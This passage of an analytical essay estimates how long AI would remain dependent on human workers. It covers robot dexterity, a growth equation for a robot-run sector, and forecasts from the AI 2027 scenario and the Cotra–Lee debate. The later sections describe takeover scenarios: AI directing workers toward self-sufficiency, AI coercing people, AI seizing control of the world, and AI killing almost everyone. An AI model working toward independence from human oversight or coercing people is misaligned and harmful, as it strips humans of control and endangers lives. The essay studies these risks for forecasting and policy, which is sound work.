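New factories can be designed for any kind of robot, but existing factories would have to build most of the first waves of robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* describes humanoids as useful "transition labor" because they fit into workplaces built for people. To replace the workers there, humanoids would need to be good with their hands.

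In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long. A human fingertip has around 1,000 touch receptors, and robot hands have nothing comparable.

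His other argument is that robots lack training data for touch. AI learned to recognize speech and images from huge collections of examples, but only after engineers had worked out how to record and process sound and pictures without losing the important information. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, store it and play it back. Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure train their robots on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not what they feel. Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks called Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking."

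The match experiment supports Brooks less than it seems to. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked all 168 hours of the week would get as much done as a person working 42 hours. When a reader raised the question of speed, Brooks replied that his argument was that current methods will not learn the tasks at all. A robotics researcher objected that the woman in the experiment had never handled anything without touch, yet found a new way to do it within about 20 seconds. The researcher expected practice to close the gap, and added that soft robot hands in the researcher's laboratory handle objects reliably without sensors.

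Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, provided a better test in 2025 when he published a list of tasks that robots could not yet do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks used the list to show how far robots had to go. According to Binder, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the tasks within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is strong evidence that robots don't need a human sense of touch for everyday handling, but weaker evidence that they can do such tasks reliably in unfamiliar places. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote.

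Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but he thinks production rarely requires one that good. People with numb fingertips can still lift a full glass without spilling. Engineers can mount a welding torch directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it. They can also add pins that guide parts into place, so nobody has to line them up by feel.

Much of the disagreement between Brooks and Binder disappears if the work can be redesigned. When a reader told Brooks about a law clerk born without a sense of touch, Brooks replied that people with such conditions could not do factory jobs unless someone restructured the work, and that humanoid makers promise to replace workers without any restructuring. Binder expects a lot of restructuring. Brooks also predicts plenty of robots within 15 years, many of them with wheels and simple grippers, built for specialized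 jobs.

Both could be right if new factories needed few people from the start while old ones kept many of their workers. The length of the handover would then depend on how quickly new factories replaced old ones, and people would stay longest in the factories that supplied the first waves of robots.

Safety could also make it hard to replace workers one at a time. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy it needs to keep its balance by at least eight, and if it falls, its metal limbs can injure anyone nearby. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied that factories can keep robots in separate work areas, and expected a robot that could safely leave those areas within about two years. Until such robots are common, a plant would have to hand over whole sections of the floor at once, even if a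 few tasks in each section still needed people.

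## How many years of dependence on human workers would this remove?

None of the four main analyses calculates how many years of dependence on human workers AI guidance would remove. Two of them, one by Shulman and the other by Davidson and Hadshar, include AI-directed workers. They estimate what those workers could produce, but not how long the same build-up would take without AI direction.

The answer also depends on the alternative. Building robots with AI-directed workers saves a great deal of time compared with leaving robots to multiply without human help, but much less compared with using workers under ordinary managers.

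### Robots with and without human help

Binder has a simple equation that can measure both savings. He imagines investors setting up a fully automated group of mines, power plants and factories inside today's economy. This robot-run sector reinvests everything it makes, and it also receives a steady supply of machines and materials from the economy that people run. If *K* is the value of its equipment, *g* is its self-reproduction rate (as in *The AI Industrial Explosion*) and *F* is the yearly supply from outside, then

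yearly growth of *K* = *gK* + *F*

If the sector starts with nothing, its equipment after *t* years is worth

*K* = (*F*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

and it reaches a target value *X* after

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gX*/*F*)

Binder's target is a robot-run sector with enough equipment to produce as much as today's whole economy, which would double total output. American businesses and households invest about 18 percent of GDP, including about 13 percent in physical things such as machines, buildings and housing. He treats 13 percent as the most the sector could get, because the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that robots can't use. Total output doubles in about five years with that supply, and still doubles in about twelve with only 0.1 percent of GDP, because most of the sector's growth comes from what it produces itself.

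If the robots instead got nothing from outside and had to multiply from equipment worth 0.01 percent of GDP, they would need 17 years to reach a target of three years of GDP, assuming *g* is 0.6. With a supply of 13 percent of GDP they would need 4.5, so human workers would save almost 13 years. But people can also build and deliver machines under ordinary managers, so the benefit of AI direction is only the amount by which it shortens the remaining 4.5 years.

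### What AI direction adds

As an illustration, the next figures apply Binder's equation, with the same target and growth rate, to a case he didn't consider, in which AI direction multiplies the yearly supply by a factor *M*. A growth rate of 0.6 is slightly below the 0.63 to 0.68 that Binder calculates in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* after including construction delays.

Ordinary management: (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3/0.13) ≈ 4.5 years
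Three times the supply: (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3/0.39) ≈ 2.9 years
Ten times the supply: (1/0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3/1.3) ≈ 1.4 years

A tenfold supply saves about three years and a threefold supply about 19 months. An *M*-fold supply can never save more than ln(*M*)/*g*, the time the robot-run sector would take to grow by a factor of *M* on its own at rate *g*. For a tenfold supply that limit is 3.8 years. The saving is smaller than this because deliveries alone provide almost two thirds of the equipment, which leaves the sector little time to multiply what it receives.

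These results assume the larger supply is available from the first day, but the human-run economy would first have to build more steel mills and machine shops. The table shows how much of the time saving remains if the supply stays at its ordinary level for a year and then jumps.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Years saved, 3 times the supply at once | The same, after one year | Years saved, 10 times the supply at once | The same, after one year |
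|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 years | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 years | 4.9 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 |

The top row is the low end of Binder's range for factories designed for robots. He expects a rate close to 0.3 if people consume part of the output. At rates between 0.3 and 0.6, AI direction would save one to four years if it took a year to organize.

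More evidence supports the lower end of that range. Combining the gains in the textile and laboratory trials gave a multiplier of only about 1.7. At a growth rate of 0.6, that multiplier would save ten months if it took effect immediately, and less than six months if it took effect after a year.

Construction delays slow the growth of the robot-run sector, which makes outside help more valuable, as the lower rows show, but they also postpone that help. At a rate of 0.6, waiting a second year for the tenfold supply would cut the saving from 2.2 years to 1.4. According to Binder's third part, once delays are about as long as the doubling time, they largely determine the growth rate, and more productive equipment barely raises it. An economy doubling every few months would therefore gain little from better-directed workers unless they also shortened construction.

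### What *M* measures

*M* is the increase in machines and materials that reach the robots, which could differ a lot from the increase in total output. Suppose AI direction only doubled total output, and people consumed no more than they do now. All the extra output could then go to the robots, raising the supply of machines and materials from 13 percent of today's GDP to 113 percent, almost a ninefold increase. This would work only if the extra output consisted of goods such as cranes, machine tools and steel. The industries that make these goods are small, so former office workers could expand them by a large factor without doubling the whole workforce, but those workers would need equipment that is scarce at the start.

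The 13 percent figure is also too high for the ordinary case. Much of today's investment replaces worn-out equipment, and diverting all of it would let the existing factories run down. If only 5 percent of GDP were available at first, the robots would need 6.0 years under ordinary management and 2.5 years with ten times the supply. That would save 3.5 years instead of 3.0, so the saving doesn't depend much on the share of GDP available.

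The number of years removed depends far more on what counts as the end of dependence. In the calculation, the robots have to match the output of *today's* economy. If they had to match the economy that people run at that time, AI direction would raise the target as well as the supply. If both rose tenfold, the robots would still take 4.5 years, so AI direction would save no time. More productive workers help robots reach a given size sooner, but those workers also remain a larger part of the economy.

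A fixed target works better for estimating when AI could survive without people, because the amount of equipment AI would need doesn't grow just because human workers produce more. Matching the whole economy is probably too demanding a target, since AI would have no use for restaurants or most housing. But however many robots there were, they would have to be able to do every kind of work that AI relied on.

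The equation also depends on robots being able to do all the physical work from the first day. If engineers still have to invent a durable hand, extra deliveries of steel and machine tools won't shorten the wait by much, but better software might. A reader of Part 5 of Binder's series argued that inaccurate simulators hold back robot training, and that AI could help fix them well before it can do every remote job, since the work is mostly programming and physics. In that case, robots might be nearly ready when AGI arrives, and AI-directed workers would save less time.

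### The timeline in *AI 2027*

Shulman expects robots to outproduce human physical labor in less than a year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario, describes a slightly slower transition in much more detail. It follows a race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which the leading American company slows down.

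In the race ending, both governments set up special economic zones in 2028 for new factories and laboratories. AI plans the zones' economies, and officials waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who lost their jobs to AI come for very high pay and company shares. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. The factory designs are generations ahead of existing ones. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons.

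By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own they would double in about a year, but they grow faster by trading with the ordinary economy, which has plenty of equipment to take apart and reuse. By late 2029, people realize that they are obsolete. A few still supply the robot economy, for example by finding unused equipment and selling it for scrap. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone.

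Human workers are therefore important for about a year and a half, from mid-2028 to late 2029. Robots could not have replaced most of the world's workers by then. If factories started at a million robots a month and doubled production over the following year, they would make about 15 million more robots by late 2029. Working at human speed around the clock, those robots could do the work of about 65 million people, or 2 percent of the three billion who might do physical work worldwide. Unless each robot did far more than a person, people could be obsolete at that point only in the sense that the robot economy could keep growing without them.

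American plants make about a million cars a month, so in the slowdown ending Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that converting a tenth of the plants would yield 100,000 robots a month. That is one robot per car, close to the figure implied by RoboFab's planned output per square foot and far below Todd's nine robots per car. The conversion begins around February 2028, and the planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of the year. This count includes autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, so it isn't comparable with forecasts of humanoid production alone.

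Getting there by midyear requires a much faster conversion than any in the past. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that with a million superintelligent AIs in charge, the economy would convert about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. The AIs would tell workers through their phones which piece to install where, and would talk to every supplier at the same time to track each delivery. As a modern example, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite, with great caution, a report that Musk built a large data center in about a tenth of the usual time.

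A fivefold speed-up would cut Tesla's expected conversion time at Fremont from almost two years to under five months. This seems possible for the assembly line, but the scenario's robots are all new designs, and a full durability test of a new gearbox would take longer than five months. The AIs would have to rely on simulations and short tests, or accept that many of the first robots might break.

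The scenario's doubling time has weak support too. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. But the comparison leaves out the weight of the suppliers' factories, the steel mills and the mines, which the robots would also have to reproduce. Binder's calculation includes these industries and gives a similar doubling time, so it is better evidence for the scenario's pace than the Tesla comparison.

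In the forum discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, Kokotajlo wrote that it was close to what he expected. He thought they might be predicting a transition two to four times slower than the one in *AI 2027*. Davidson agreed that they weren't far apart but gave no figure of his own. The transition in *AI 2027* takes a year and a half, so one two to four times slower would take three to six years. That range includes the 4.5 years from Binder's equation under ordinary management.

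This agreement doesn't add much evidence, because the estimates share ideas. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Shulman's interview for details of how AI would direct workers, and say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report on how fast robots could multiply.

AI direction might save one to four years. That is a large share of the time between the arrival of AGI and the end of its dependence on human workers, which is the only time governments would have to respond. The saving matters much less for predicting the calendar year in which robots take over physical work, because the date of AGI's arrival is far more uncertain. In his August summary, Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the question of whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

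### Ten years or fifty

Other forecasts start from today and include the years it takes to develop the AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that she considers clearer than AGI. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

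An AI could be highly capable and still not meet this definition. In the original post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots while human workers still did the job. If those workers died, the AI might not build robots fast enough to keep the electricity on. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten (by early 2036).

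In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases this mostly on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held the business back, and doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars took years longer than expected because nobody could predict how long it would take to go from handling 99 percent of situations to 99.99 percent.

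These examples are good evidence about companies that had to earn a profit from each delivery or ride under ordinary management, but weaker evidence about a boom in which AI does the engineering and investors compete to fund it. Cotra's forecast already assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence, and she expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about production. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Going from a first batch of 10,000 to 100 million is about 13 doublings, so his range means one doubling every 9 to 18 months. That is close to the 10 to 16 months that Denain and Rivière expect for mature types of robot after a surge in demand. Lee's forecast is long mainly because of the years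 before that prototype exists and the last few tasks that robots can't do.

AI-directed workers could speed up the 13 doublings, especially by converting factories at the start. They would help less with hardware problems, such as motors that wear out in a week. If Lee is right about hardware, AI direction might shorten a wait of several decades by a few years.

Cotra also thinks dependence on human workers could end without a large robot industry. Superintelligent AI might instead direct people and machines in laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

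### Expertise and hands

AI depends on people for both expertise and manual labor, and these two kinds of dependence could end many years apart. AI direction would reduce the need for expertise first. For example, once AI can tell an untrained worker how to repair a pump, someone still has to do the repair, but that person doesn't have to be a mechanic.

Binder's breakdown of industrial work in part five of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could take over much of the knowledge work early. The tasks that people could do remotely are mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. These remote jobs require bachelor's degrees, mostly in engineering, somewhat less often than American jobs overall, and graduate degrees far less often.

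Lee's objection concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from failing. He sees similar gaps in written knowledge throughout the economy.

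Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error. Binder similarly argues that remote jobs also require undocumented know-how, so an AI able to do all of them must already be good at acquiring it. People need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines, and other copies of an AI could use whatever one copy learned.

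The human-labor phase would also be easier than Lee's example, because the specialists would still be there. AI could watch them through cameras and ask why they changed a setting. They might not cooperate, since they would be training their replacements, and video doesn't record what a technician feels. But the knowledge would be lost only if AI failed to collect it before the specialists left.

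Lee wonders whether moving this know-how from Taiwan is the main obstacle to building more American chip plants. If so, AI coaching could be more valuable in chipmaking than in robot assembly, where most jobs need little training. Judging by Andy's machining test, though, current AI cannot yet reliably coach people in such work.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra asked Lee about a world in which an AI population no longer needs experts and relies on a thousand people for unskilled physical work. These people would wear cameras on their heads and get directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of workers, though he expects such an arrangement to be possible a decade or more before full automation.

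Lee argued that if only a thousand bodies were necessary, the AI could use robots that break down every week and keep repairing them. Cotra said she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people filling the gaps between them. Lee still disagreed, because the gaps are spread across the world. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines get stuck, and others have to climb telephone poles or pull fiber-optic cables through crawl spaces. A robot may do 99 percent of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest.

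Arithmetic gives numbers similar to Lee's. If three billion people do physical work and machines took over 99 percent of it, 30 million people would still be needed. To get down to 3,000 people in an economy of the same size, machines would have to do 99.9999 percent. Cotra's number is easier to reach because she imagines a much smaller economy, one that supports AI and little else. If that economy had three million workers, counting both people and robots, 3,000 people would be one in a thousand. Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is about how much of the modern economy AI would need.

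Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. Getting from 30 million to 3,000 would take about 13 halvings. If AI direction doubled each worker's productivity, it would provide one of those halvings, and a tenfold gain would provide a little over three, so automation would have to provide the rest. AI direction could still let almost anybody do the remaining jobs, which might matter more than the number of jobs.

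Lee, who is thinking of a whole society that AI controls, doubts that people would accept this role. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that high pay would attract plenty of workers, who would believe they were taking jobs under their own government. Assembling ten million robots a year would take fewer than a million people, so the factories could fill their positions even if most workers refused. Refusal would be more effective in mines, power plants and other places that depend on a few people who are hard to replace.

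That leverage would weaken as AI needed fewer people. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of workers, it might get enough of them by coercing a few people or finding volunteers. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still help with some tasks, and nobody can tell whether the AI could manage without them.
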